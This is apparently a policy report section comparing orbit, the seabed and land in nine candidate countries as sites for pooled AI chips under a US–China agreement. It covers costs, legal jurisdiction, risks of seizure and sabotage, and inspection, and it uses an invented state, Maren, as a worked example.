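Chips in orbit or on the seabed would be harder to reach than chips in a data center on land, because soldiers can't easily board a satellite or open a sealed underwater cabin. But people on land would still control the satellite's commands and the cabin's power, so an attacker would probably go for the control room or the place where the cable comes ashore. Neither satellites nor seabed cabins could hold a large pool of chips soon. By late 2026 companies had launched only a few data-center AI chips, and the first phase of China's newest underwater data center had a capacity of 2.3 MW.

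### What has flown

The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The company claims that the chip was about a hundred times more powerful than any earlier GPU in orbit, and that the satellite was the first to train an AI model in space. It plans to launch at least 25 more satellites. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's main difficulty will be booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

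Google is testing a different design, called Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, close enough for lasers to link them at data-center speeds. The researchers also put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. Its memory first showed irregularities at almost three times the dose they expect over five years. Particles also caused silent errors, at a rate of about one in three million answers from a trained model. That rate is probably tolerable for answering questions, but the researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

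Google's first prototype reached orbit on 1 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, the prototype has four chips and solar panels rated at about one kilowatt, and Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links.

China has put more satellites in orbit, with weaker processors. In May 2025 a Chinese rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which its developers hope to expand to about 2,800. They say these 12 can together perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, roughly what two or three H100s can do with 8-bit numbers.

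SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio communications in the US, to approve up to a million data center satellites. The FCC agreed on 25 November. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports objections from Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, partly over the risk of collisions.

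The FCC's approval covers only backup radio links for tracking and commanding the satellites, and questions about debris remain open, especially above 600 kilometers, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040. It hopes to start much earlier, and its stock market filing gave 2028 as the earliest date, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*.

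Each satellite would generate up to 250 kW, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That is enough to power about 170 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each. Powering the 100,000 on Maren, the invented island state, would take 600 satellites. A million satellites could run about eight times as many chips as the world had at the end of 2025.

### How large a radiator a gigawatt needs

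A data center on land can pass its heat to air or water. In the vacuum of space, a satellite has to radiate it away, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

power = ε × σ × area × *T*⁴

Here *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, which has a value of 1. For a good radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 at 300 K, or 27°C, each square meter gives off:

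0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 413 watts

Almost all the electricity that goes into chips comes out as heat. One gigawatt, enough for about 670,000 H100-equivalents, therefore needs:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 413 ≈ 2.4 million square meters

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so the panels would cover half that area, or 1.2 square kilometers (about 170 soccer fields). This assumes each panel is equally warm all over, stays edge-on to the sun and faces only cold space. In low orbit the panels would also absorb heat from the Earth, which might add 15 percent to the area, and spare panels would add more.

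The radiators would still be smaller than the solar panels. At the panel efficiency that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for SpaceX's existing satellites, generating a gigawatt takes about 3.7 square kilometers of panels. Heat therefore makes orbital data centers large and heavy, but not impossible.

Hotter radiators can be much smaller because the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of their temperature. New Atlas lists 110 square meters of double-sided radiators for SpaceX's satellites. To shed the peak load of 250 kW, they would have to run at about 385 K (112°C), which is hotter than most chips can safely operate. At half that load, 325 K (52°C) would be enough. The satellites may use much less than their peak power most of the time, or SpaceX may plan to use heat pumps to run the radiators hotter than the chips, which takes extra energy.

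### What it would cost to launch

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think data centers in orbit could begin to compete with those on land if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite like a recent SpaceX one would cost about $810 per kilowatt of solar power for each year of use. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites.

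The price could fall that far by about 2035 if it kept dropping by 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass launched. To reach that total, SpaceX would have to launch its new Starship rocket about 180 times a year on average. The Free Press Journal puts current prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is much more optimistic. He said earlier in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. The outside experts cited in the article doubt that orbital data centers are feasible, because launches are scarce and expensive and the chips need protection from heat and radiation. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) calls the plan unproven.

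SpaceX's recent satellites weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. At that ratio, satellites producing a gigawatt would weigh 20,500 tonnes. Launching them would cost $31 billion to $60 billion at current prices, possibly as much as a gigawatt data center on land, including its chips. If launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, it would cost about $4 billion. Free sunlight would save little, because electricity costs much less than the chips. Companies might still choose orbit to avoid waiting for permits and grid connections.

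### A satellite still has a host

No country owns orbit, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities. Both the United States and China have joined the treaty.

If SpaceX or Google launched American-registered satellites, the US government could give orders to the company that runs them, just as it could if the chips were in Virginia. China would therefore have little reason to see the satellites as neutral.

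A third state could register the satellites instead. The 1975 Registration Convention requires the registering country to be a launching state, which includes a country that pays another to launch for it. Maren could buy 600 satellites, hire American or Chinese rockets and become the host state with none of the chips on its soil. When a launch involves several countries, they choose one to register the satellite and can agree separately on who controls it.

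The International Space Station has worked under such an agreement since 1998. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the parts it registers, and none can easily run the station alone. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station at the right height, while American solar panels supply much of the Russian side's electricity. The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and China could similarly each control something that a shared group of satellites needs. But nothing on the space station would decide an arms race, and its partners had astronauts on board to bring home alive.

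### Seizing satellites from the ground

Capturing the satellites one by one would be slow. American astronauts caught two stray communications satellites in 1984 and brought them home in the Space Shuttle, which no longer flies. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead one into a higher orbit. A patron that captured one of Maren's satellites would gain about 170 chips and have 599 satellites left to capture. No country has the spacecraft to bring them back to Earth undamaged at that scale.

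A patron could take over the control center much more easily. If its troops occupied Maren's capital, they might find the passwords, engineers and antennas in one building. Maren's government could also hand over all 600 satellites by sending a file. The patron wouldn't have to supply power or cooling, and it could start using the chips as soon as they accepted its commands.

Hackers might be able to take control of chips in orbit, or cut off access to them, without seizing a building on the ground. In 2011, a US congressional commission reported that someone had twice gained enough access to NASA's Terra satellite in 2008 to command it, though the intruder sent no commands. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat satellite network without interfering with the satellite itself.

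Starcloud will connect its satellites through SpaceX's Starlink network so that they don't have to send data directly to ground stations. This means SpaceX could also cut them off. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, although he had supplied the service to Ukraine elsewhere.

Jamming can temporarily block a satellite's radio link. Lasers, which SpaceX intends to use for most communication, are harder to jam because their beams are so narrow. Jamming would not stop a training run if the program and data were already on board, but it could keep the rightful owners from sending a shutdown order.

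Under current plans, slow links between satellites would also limit what a thief could do. The laser terminals that Starcloud is buying carry up to 25 gigabits per second between satellites, while large training runs on Google's chips need hundreds of gigabits per second for each chip. A patron that took over those satellites could run existing models on them but would struggle to combine them for a frontier training run. Google's tight formation is meant to remove that limit, which would also make the satellites more useful to a thief.

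Putting the chips in orbit has a clear advantage for an agreement, because a patron that seized control of them would have to break their locks remotely. If it captured Maren's data center on land, it could work on the locks by hand. If the chips needed signed permission from both rivals, a captured control center might be nearly useless. However, anyone who had hidden a weakness in the chips before launch could also exploit it remotely, and inspectors could no longer take a chip apart to look for it.

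### Watching satellites and destroying them

Inspectors would do most of their work before launch, when they could count the chips, examine the software and seal the satellite. They would also have to watch every launch site for undeclared chips. The Outer Space Treaty gives countries a right to visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not satellites in Earth orbit.

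After launch, radar and telescopes could confirm that the satellites were still there. Their heat could indicate roughly how heavily the chips were being used. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a radiator that sheds the full load at 300 K cools to about 252 K when the load falls by half. An infrared telescope might detect that change, although an operator could hide it with electric heaters. The heat would not show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

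Repairs are hardly possible either, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips to make up for failures. An inspector who received no signal from 20 chips on a satellite could not easily tell whether the chips had broken or somebody had removed them from the monitoring system.

Both rivals can destroy satellites. In 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites, which was orbiting about 860 kilometers up, and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States shot down a failing spy satellite the next year. Destroying 600 satellites one at a time would take many missiles, and the debris would threaten everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. A nuclear explosion could disable many at once. In 1962 a US nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific damaged satellites for months afterward.

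Orbit may therefore suit mutually assured compute destruction better than neutral custody. Satellites in near-polar orbits regularly pass over both rivals, so neither could keep its chips out of the other's reach. The arrangement would not need a host country like Mongolia or Canada, and a strike would kill nobody directly. But it would be hard to confine the damage to the two rivals, and a country that had joined no agreement could lose its weather forecasts and communications.

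### Servers under the sea

Microsoft ran the best-known test of an underwater data center, Project Natick. In spring 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder, 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters wide, about 36 meters to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Finds Underwater Data Centers Practical* reports that the cylinder held 12 racks with 864 servers, had a power load of 240 kW and was filled with dry nitrogen. Microsoft pulled it up in summer 2020.

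Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The control group had 135 servers, and Heise's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* reports that eight of them, or 5.9 percent, broke. The underwater rate was therefore about 0.7 percent, or some six servers. Microsoft credits the steady, cool temperature and perhaps the nitrogen. Eight failures are too few to establish an exact ratio, but the result at least shows that servers can run for two years without anyone touching them.

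Microsoft has not continued Project Natick. Noelle Walsh, who heads its data center operations, told Data Center Dynamics that the system had worked but that she wasn't building underwater data centers anywhere in the world (*Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*).

Chinese companies have gone further. A site off Lingshui, on the island of Hainan, finished its first phase in November 2023 and opened an AI computing center in February 2025. China Daily reports plans for 100 cabins in three phases. The local grid company put the installed capacity for all three phases at 24,000 kilovolt-amperes, or at most 24 MW. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* describes cabins 35 meters deep that hold up to 500 servers each, and warns that repairs may require lifting a whole cabin to the surface.

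The newer site is about 10 kilometers off Lingang, in Shanghai. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) says the site began operating in May 2026 and has a planned capacity of 24 MW. The first phase is only 2.3 MW, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). That could power about 1,500 H100-equivalents. The second phase had not begun as of June.

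The developer, HiCloud, planned to invest 1.6 billion yuan (about $223 million) in both phases, or roughly $9 million per megawatt. Jensen Huang estimates that an AI data center on land costs $15 million to $25 million per megawatt before Nvidia's equipment, so building under water doesn't look especially expensive. But HiCloud's figure predates construction, and a small first project is a weak guide to what a gigawatt would cost.

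The Lingang site still depends heavily on the shore, although seawater does most of the cooling. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes a steel platform above the water with the power equipment and a 1,950-ton cabin below with the servers. Electricity comes from an offshore wind farm, the grid on land and backup diesel generators. Anyone who seized the platform could turn off the servers without going underwater, and a ship's anchor could break the cable to shore.

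### Who governs the seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean into zones. China has joined it. The United States hasn't, but follows most of its rules as customary law.

A coastal state is sovereign over the water and seabed of its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the coast. Foreign ships may pass through but may not stop without a good reason, and foreign submarines have to travel on the surface. Natick and both Chinese sites were built within this zone. A data center there is under the same government as one on the nearby coast, and that government's police can reach it by boat.

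Beyond the territorial sea, an exclusive economic zone can extend to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from the coast. The coastal state doesn't own this water, but it alone can authorize installations for economic purposes, and it has jurisdiction over them. It can normally keep ships 500 meters away from them. A patron's warship could lawfully wait a kilometer from the platform for months, which it could not do in the territorial sea.

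On the high seas, any country may build an installation that international law permits, and no country can claim sovereignty over the water. A coastal state may still have rights over the seabed below if its continental shelf extends that far. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no equally clear rule for a sealed cabin far out on the ocean floor. The owner's government would probably claim jurisdiction. No local police could seize or protect the cabin.

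Navies can take offshore platforms quickly. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged an American warship, the US Navy told the crew of an Iranian oil platform in the Gulf to leave and shelled it. Marines then landed by helicopter and blew it up. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not been justified in attacking Iran's platforms, but the ruling came in 2003, too late to protect them.

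Sabotage is also easier to deny at sea. In September 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines, which lay 70 to 80 meters down on the Baltic seabed, twice as deep as the Hainan cabins. German investigators took months to trace the attack to a small group of divers on a rented sailing yacht.

### The submarine that the CIA lifted

Much deeper water doesn't stop a great power that has time to prepare. In 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in about 5,000 meters of water in the North Pacific. The CIA spent years building a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, with a giant claw to lift the wreck. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes wanted to mine metals from the seabed.

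The ship reached the wreck in July 1974. Soviet vessels watched but did not work out what the ship was doing. The claw gripped a section of the submarine that weighed about 1,750 tons, slightly less than the cabin at Lingang. Part of the claw broke on the way up and most of the section fell back, but the ship recovered a piece containing the bodies of six Soviet sailors. Newspapers revealed the operation in 1975, and the CIA gave up its plan for a second attempt.

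A cabin full of working chips would be easier to lift than a sunken submarine, because its builders would have designed it for lifting. But it would be much harder to take in secret. Its owners would lose contact with it as soon as the thieves cut the cable, whereas the Soviet navy didn't know exactly where its sunken submarine was. The thieves would then have to sail the chips home, which would give the other side days to catch them.

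That delay makes the deep seabed more interesting for storing chips than for running them. A sealed container of switched-off chips 5,000 meters down could send a regular signal to show that nobody had moved it. Raising it would take a large specialized ship and many hours in the open. But the container would have to withstand about 500 times normal air pressure, and a small leak could ruin everything inside. The rivals would also have to watch the surface above it for years, and one with a better deep-sea fleet would have an advantage it wouldn't have at a warehouse.

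### Land, orbit and seabed compared

| | Land in a third state | Orbit | Seabed near the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Troops or the host's police can enter in hours | Capture in space is impractical, but a control center or stolen passwords could be enough | Whoever holds the platform and cable landing controls the site, and a crane ship can lift the cabins |
| Destruction | Missiles, drones or sabotage, with a risk to people nearby | Missiles or a nuclear explosion, with debris that harms other countries | Divers or drones, with little risk to bystanders and a good chance of denial |
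| Inspection | Inspectors can enter, open machines and stay | Thorough before launch, then only signals, radar and heat | Remote sensors, or lifting a cabin to open it |
| Cost | $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, with chips | $31 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt for launch alone at 2026 prices | About $9 million per megawatt in the plan for Lingang, plus lifting for repairs |

Chips in orbit or on the seabed would still need a trustworthy host. A weak country that registered the satellites or owned the coast would face the same threats and offers as one with the chips on its soil, and inspectors would find it harder to notice if it gave in. For a large pool in the next few years, land is the only one of the three options where inspectors could walk into the site and builders already know how to build at the right size.

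## How do the candidate countries compare?

None of the nine candidate countries is independent of both the United States and China. Switzerland comes closest to what a neutral custodian needs. Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Canada suit hostage siting better because each borders one of the rivals. The UAE suits neither scheme, although it is building one of the world's largest AI campuses.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rank about 200 countries and territories on the rule of law and on political stability. In recent editions, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Singapore, Canada and New Zealand have ranked in roughly the top quarter on both, and the UAE somewhat lower. Mongolia has ranked near the middle on the rule of law and higher on stability, and Kazakhstan has ranked in the lower half on both. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which is more relevant to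 bribery, scores countries from 0 (very corrupt) to 100 (very clean). The scores below are from its 2024 edition.

### Switzerland, Norway and Iceland

Switzerland has no military allies. About half its exports go to the EU, and the United States buys more of them than any other country. Its corruption score is 81. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which serves researchers, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 percent tariff on many Swiss goods, compared with 15 percent for most EU goods. Switzerland didn't retaliate, and in November it got the rate down to 15 percent, partly by promising that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States. The dispute wasn't about neutrality, but it showed how badly the United States can hurt Switzerland without violating Swiss neutrality.

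Norway scores 81, belongs to NATO and sends most of its gas to the rest of Europe. In July 2025 OpenAI and two partners announced a 230 MW data center near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips planned by the end of 2026. A recent dispute over Norway's sovereign wealth fund tested the country's independence. In August 2025 the fund announced that it had dropped the American company Caterpillar because Israeli forces were using its bulldozers, and the US State Department protested. In November Norway's parliament suspended the ethics rules behind such decisions, because the government feared they would force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Norway's wealth makes it hard to bribe, but the fund has about half its money in the United States, so Norway has a lot to lose in a quarrel with Washington.

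Iceland is in NATO too, and the United States has been responsible for its defense since 1951. Iceland exports mostly to Europe and scores 77. It has several commercial data centers, all small by AI standards. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys, which are used to make steel, from Iceland and Norway, although both countries belong to its single market and their governments objected.

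### Singapore, Kazakhstan and Mongolia

Singapore has no treaty that obliges a great power to defend it, though American ships and aircraft use its bases. China is its largest trading partner in goods, and the United States is its largest foreign investor. Singapore's score of 84 is the third highest in the world. It has more than 1.4 GW of data centers of all kinds and limits new ones because land and power are scarce.

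In February 2025, Singapore police charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's trade minister said the country had no duty to enforce other governments' export controls, but would not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. That position is sensible for a country between two rivals, but the police acted only after the servers had left. A country holding pooled chips would need to act before they left.

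Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. About 80 percent of its oil exports leave through a pipeline across Russia, and China is one of its main trading partners. In June 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said on stage with Putin in St. Petersburg that Kazakhstan would not recognize the Russian-backed breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine. Within weeks, a Russian court ordered the pipeline to close for 30 days over paperwork, though a higher court replaced the order with a fine. Kazakhstan scores 40. In July 2025, it opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

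Tokayev showed courage, because only five months earlier he had needed Russia's help to stay in power. During violent protests in January 2022, he asked the alliance for troops, and about 2,500 came, most of them Russian. They left within two weeks. Kazakhstan has looked after its nuclear fuel bank well, but it would be in a weak position if Russia demanded something more valuable.

Mongolia has no military allies. It calls the United States, Japan and other distant democracies its "third neighbors", to balance Russia and China. About 90 percent of its exports go to China, and nearly all its fuel comes from Russia. Its score of 33 is the lowest of the nine, and it has no large AI data center. When Putin visited in September 2024, Mongolia had a duty to arrest him under a warrant from the International Criminal Court, to which it belongs. It gave him a ceremonial welcome instead, and a government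 spokesperson cited the country's dependence on its neighbors for energy. The court's judges later ruled that Mongolia had broken its obligations. This is strong evidence against Mongolia as a neutral custodian, because it openly broke a treaty to avoid offending a supplier.

### Canada and New Zealand

Canada belongs to NATO and to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. About three-quarters of its exports go to the United States. Canada scores 75. In May 2025, Bell Canada announced plans for up to 500 MW of AI data centers in British Columbia.

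Canada has resisted pressure from China better than pressure from the United States. In December 2018 it arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at America's request. China jailed two Canadians and held them for almost three years, but Canada did not release the executive until the United States settled her case. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

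Australia is New Zealand's only formal ally with a duty to defend it. In 1986, the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand because New Zealand banned nuclear-armed ships, and the ban is still in place. New Zealand scores 83. China buys about a quarter of the country's goods exports. Microsoft and Amazon have cloud data centers there, but nobody trains frontier models in them.

New Zealand's distance from both rivals would delay an attack, but a large navy can get there. In February 2025 Chinese warships held live-fire exercises between Australia and New Zealand. New Zealand accepted that the exercises were legal but complained about the short notice, which forced airliners to change course. Uruguay is similarly remote, and China might trust it more because, unlike New Zealand, it doesn't belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But Uruguay generates only about a third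 as much electricity as New Zealand.

### What the UAE is building

The largest attempt so far to put frontier chips in a small third country is in the UAE. The UAE hosts American forces, but no treaty obliges the United States to defend it. China is one of its main trading partners. It scores 68 out of 100 on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where a higher score means less perceived corruption.

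In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project, and its first 200 MW are due in 2026. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the 200 MW as expected and the first phase's progress as unclear. Everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

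The UAE's data centers together used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW. Stargate's first gigawatt would need about three times as much at full load. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that the whole Middle East has only about 1 GW of data centers of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned.

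Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the company leading the project. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), G42 provides the land, the buildings and the money, and American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems. Under a separate deal, Microsoft operates its own cloud inside G42's data centers.

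This is close to the division of control in the Maren example, except that only one of the rivals takes part. Chavez warns that without a clear legal framework, the host's sovereignty over the buildings may outweigh American influence over what happens inside them.

A site's gradual growth can also weaken American oversight. Chavez imagines an operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. No single step is large enough to require a new review, so the site can become far bigger than officials approved. A siting agreement could prevent this by capping the site's total power as well as its number of chips.

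### Chips with an expiry date

The United States has released chips to the UAE in stages. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chavez expected a fifth of them to go to G42 and the rest to American companies working there.

The first actual approvals were much smaller. On 19 November 2025, the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). A GB300 does roughly as much work as two and a half H100s, so each company could buy the equivalent of up to about 88,000 H100s, slightly less than Maren's stock. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

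A US rule of July 2026 went much further. It allows three groups to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license: the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 with its cloud business, Core42 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). State-owned companies don't count as government agencies, and everyone else in the country still needs a license.

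The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply for a new approval. The rule doesn't explain what becoming an American company means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that US export control experts had never seen such a requirement and didn't know how seriously to take it. The requirement could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 would not comment on the talks.

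### What G42 gave up for access

G42 once worked with both rivals. Huawei supplied some of its servers, and G42 owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023, G42 announced that it would phase out Chinese hardware. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) quotes its chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying that G42 had to make a choice "for better or worse". Two months later, Xiao said that G42 had sold all its investments in China (Bloomberg, 2024).

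In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. A binding agreement between the companies requires G42 to follow American export rules and, according to Microsoft, to screen out Chinese customers. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. TNW reports that by February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system to American specifications so that US officials could check who was using its chips.

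Some Americans still doubt that G42 has cut its ties with China. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that the company tried to obscure those ties by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported claims by unnamed US intelligence sources that technology from G42 had helped China improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The think tank FDD (2025) described the report as unconfirmed. These claims don't show that anyone has diverted chips from the new sites, but a host can stay under suspicion long after changing its suppliers.

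The UAE's experience is discouraging for a neutral custodian. The country wanted to do business with both sides, and Washington made it choose by controlling the supply of chips. Unlike the owner of a mine or a military base, a chip supplier keeps its bargaining power after the site is built, because the host soon needs newer chips. An agreement that stopped chip production would weaken this pressure, while Plan A would preserve it.

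The monitoring system is more encouraging. If it works as officials describe, a proud and wealthy government has let a foreign power watch how a national company uses its computers. Under a chip agreement, a host would have to accept similar monitoring, but by China as well as the United States.

### Saudi Arabia has fewer promises

Saudi Arabia is pursuing a similar plan through Humain, which intends to build 3 GW of data centers by 2030. Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities* reports that the state's investment fund now owns 51 percent of Humain and the oil company Aramco owns 49 percent.

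Humain has a license that Washington can revoke, while G42 has a standing permission until April. Chavez expects Humain to own and operate everything at its Nvidia sites, so Americans would see less of what happens there than at a Microsoft-run site. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, EnterpriseAM reports. Saudi Arabia has therefore kept more freedom to deal with both the United States and China, but so far its access to American chips is less secure.

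### American licenses reach every host

The US has some of the same leverage over the other candidates. According to Mondaq, US guidance from May 2026 requires exporters to get a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery to Singapore or the UAE. A Swiss host therefore couldn't receive new Nvidia chips for a Chinese owner without US approval. The siting agreement would have to guarantee replacements and spare parts for both sides, or China would have to rely on its own chips.

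An abandoned American policy gives a rough idea of which candidates Washington trusts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips and capped access for most other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Canada, Norway and New Zealand were among the 18, while the other six candidates would have faced caps. China would probably trust those three countries least.

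### What digital embassies show about trust

A digital embassy is a set of servers that one government keeps in another country under its own control. Estonia has kept copies of its most important government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, in case an attack destroys the originals or cuts them off. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission, according to EnterpriseAM. Monaco has since chosen Luxembourg for its own digital embassy.

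Estonia had good reasons to trust Luxembourg with its servers. Both countries belong to the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg is far from Russia. Luxembourg's government owns highly secure data centers and was willing to give the servers legal protection like an embassy's. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would let foreign governments keep data centers there under their own laws, and the World Economic Forum has promoted similar arrangements. No Gulf state has yet placed a digital embassy of its own abroad.

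Estonia therefore picked an ally, which is easy for one depositor, but the United States and China have no ally in common. At a chip site, the legal protection would bar the host's police from entering to seize the chips, but also from entering to stop the owner from starting a forbidden training run. An agreement could keep this ban while giving international inspectors the right to enter at any time.

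### Rating the nine countries

The ratings in the table below are judgments based on the profiles and the evidence in earlier sections. Power is the ability to supply the roughly 3 GW needed to run a tenth of the AI chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Stability includes the rule of law. Defensibility covers seizure by foreign troops but not missile strikes. Independence is the government's ability to refuse a demand.

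| Country | Power | Stability | Defensibility | Independence from Washington | Independence from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Medium: would need new plants | Strong: old institutions, little corruption | Strong: mountains, conscripts and mostly NATO neighbors | Medium: neutral, but gave ground over tariffs | Strong: sells far more to Europe and America |
| Norway | Strong: large hydropower supply | Strong: rich and well governed | Medium: NATO help, but a border with Russia | Weak: a close ally with much of its wealth in America | Strong: sells mainly to Europe |
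| Iceland | Weak: enough for 1 percent of the chips | Strong: old democracy | Weak: no army | Weak: relies on America for defense | Strong: sells mainly to Europe |
| Singapore | Weak: imports its gas and has little land | Strong: very little corruption | Medium: good forces, but no room to retreat | Medium: close military ties, but no alliance | Medium: China is its largest trading partner |
| UAE | Strong: builds power plants quickly | Medium: a few people decide, and war has reached it | Medium: American help, but Iran is close | Weak: needs American chips and weapons | Medium: trades with China, but gave up its AI hardware |
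| Kazakhstan | Medium: about a fifth of its output | Weak: unrest in 2022, high corruption | Weak: long borders with Russia and China | Strong: Washington has few means of pressure | Weak: China is a neighbor and major customer |
| Mongolia | Weak: generates too little | Medium: real elections, high corruption | Weak: help must cross Russia or China | Strong: Washington has few means of pressure | Weak: China buys most of its exports |
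| Canada | Strong: the largest supply of the nine | Strong: old democracy | Medium: safe from everyone except the United States | Weak: dropped a tax in two days | Strong: held firm over the Huawei arrest |
| New Zealand | Medium: would need new plants | Strong: very little corruption | Medium: far away, but small forces | Medium: keeps its nuclear ban, but shares intelligence | Medium: China is its largest customer |

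A simple way to rank the countries for neutral custody is to give two points for each strong rating, one for each medium and none for each weak. The total for stored chips leaves out the power rating. Weighting every quality equally is crude. A weak rating for independence matters more than the two points lost, because the other rival would probably refuse the host altogether.

| Country | Custody of running chips (out of 10) | Custody of stored chips (out of 8) | Rival likely to refuse it as custodian | Use in hostage siting |
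|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8 | 7 | Neither | None: far from both rivals |
| New Zealand | 6 | 5 | Possibly China | None: far from both rivals |
| Singapore | 5 | 5 | Neither | None: American forces use its bases |
| Norway | 7 | 5 | China | None: far from both rivals |
| Canada | 7 | 5 | China | First choice for Chinese chips |
| UAE | 5 | 3 | China | None: far from China, with American forces present |
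| Iceland | 4 | 4 | China | Second choice for Chinese chips |
| Mongolia | 3 | 3 | United States | First choice for American chips in storage |
| Kazakhstan | 3 | 2 | United States | First choice for running American chips |

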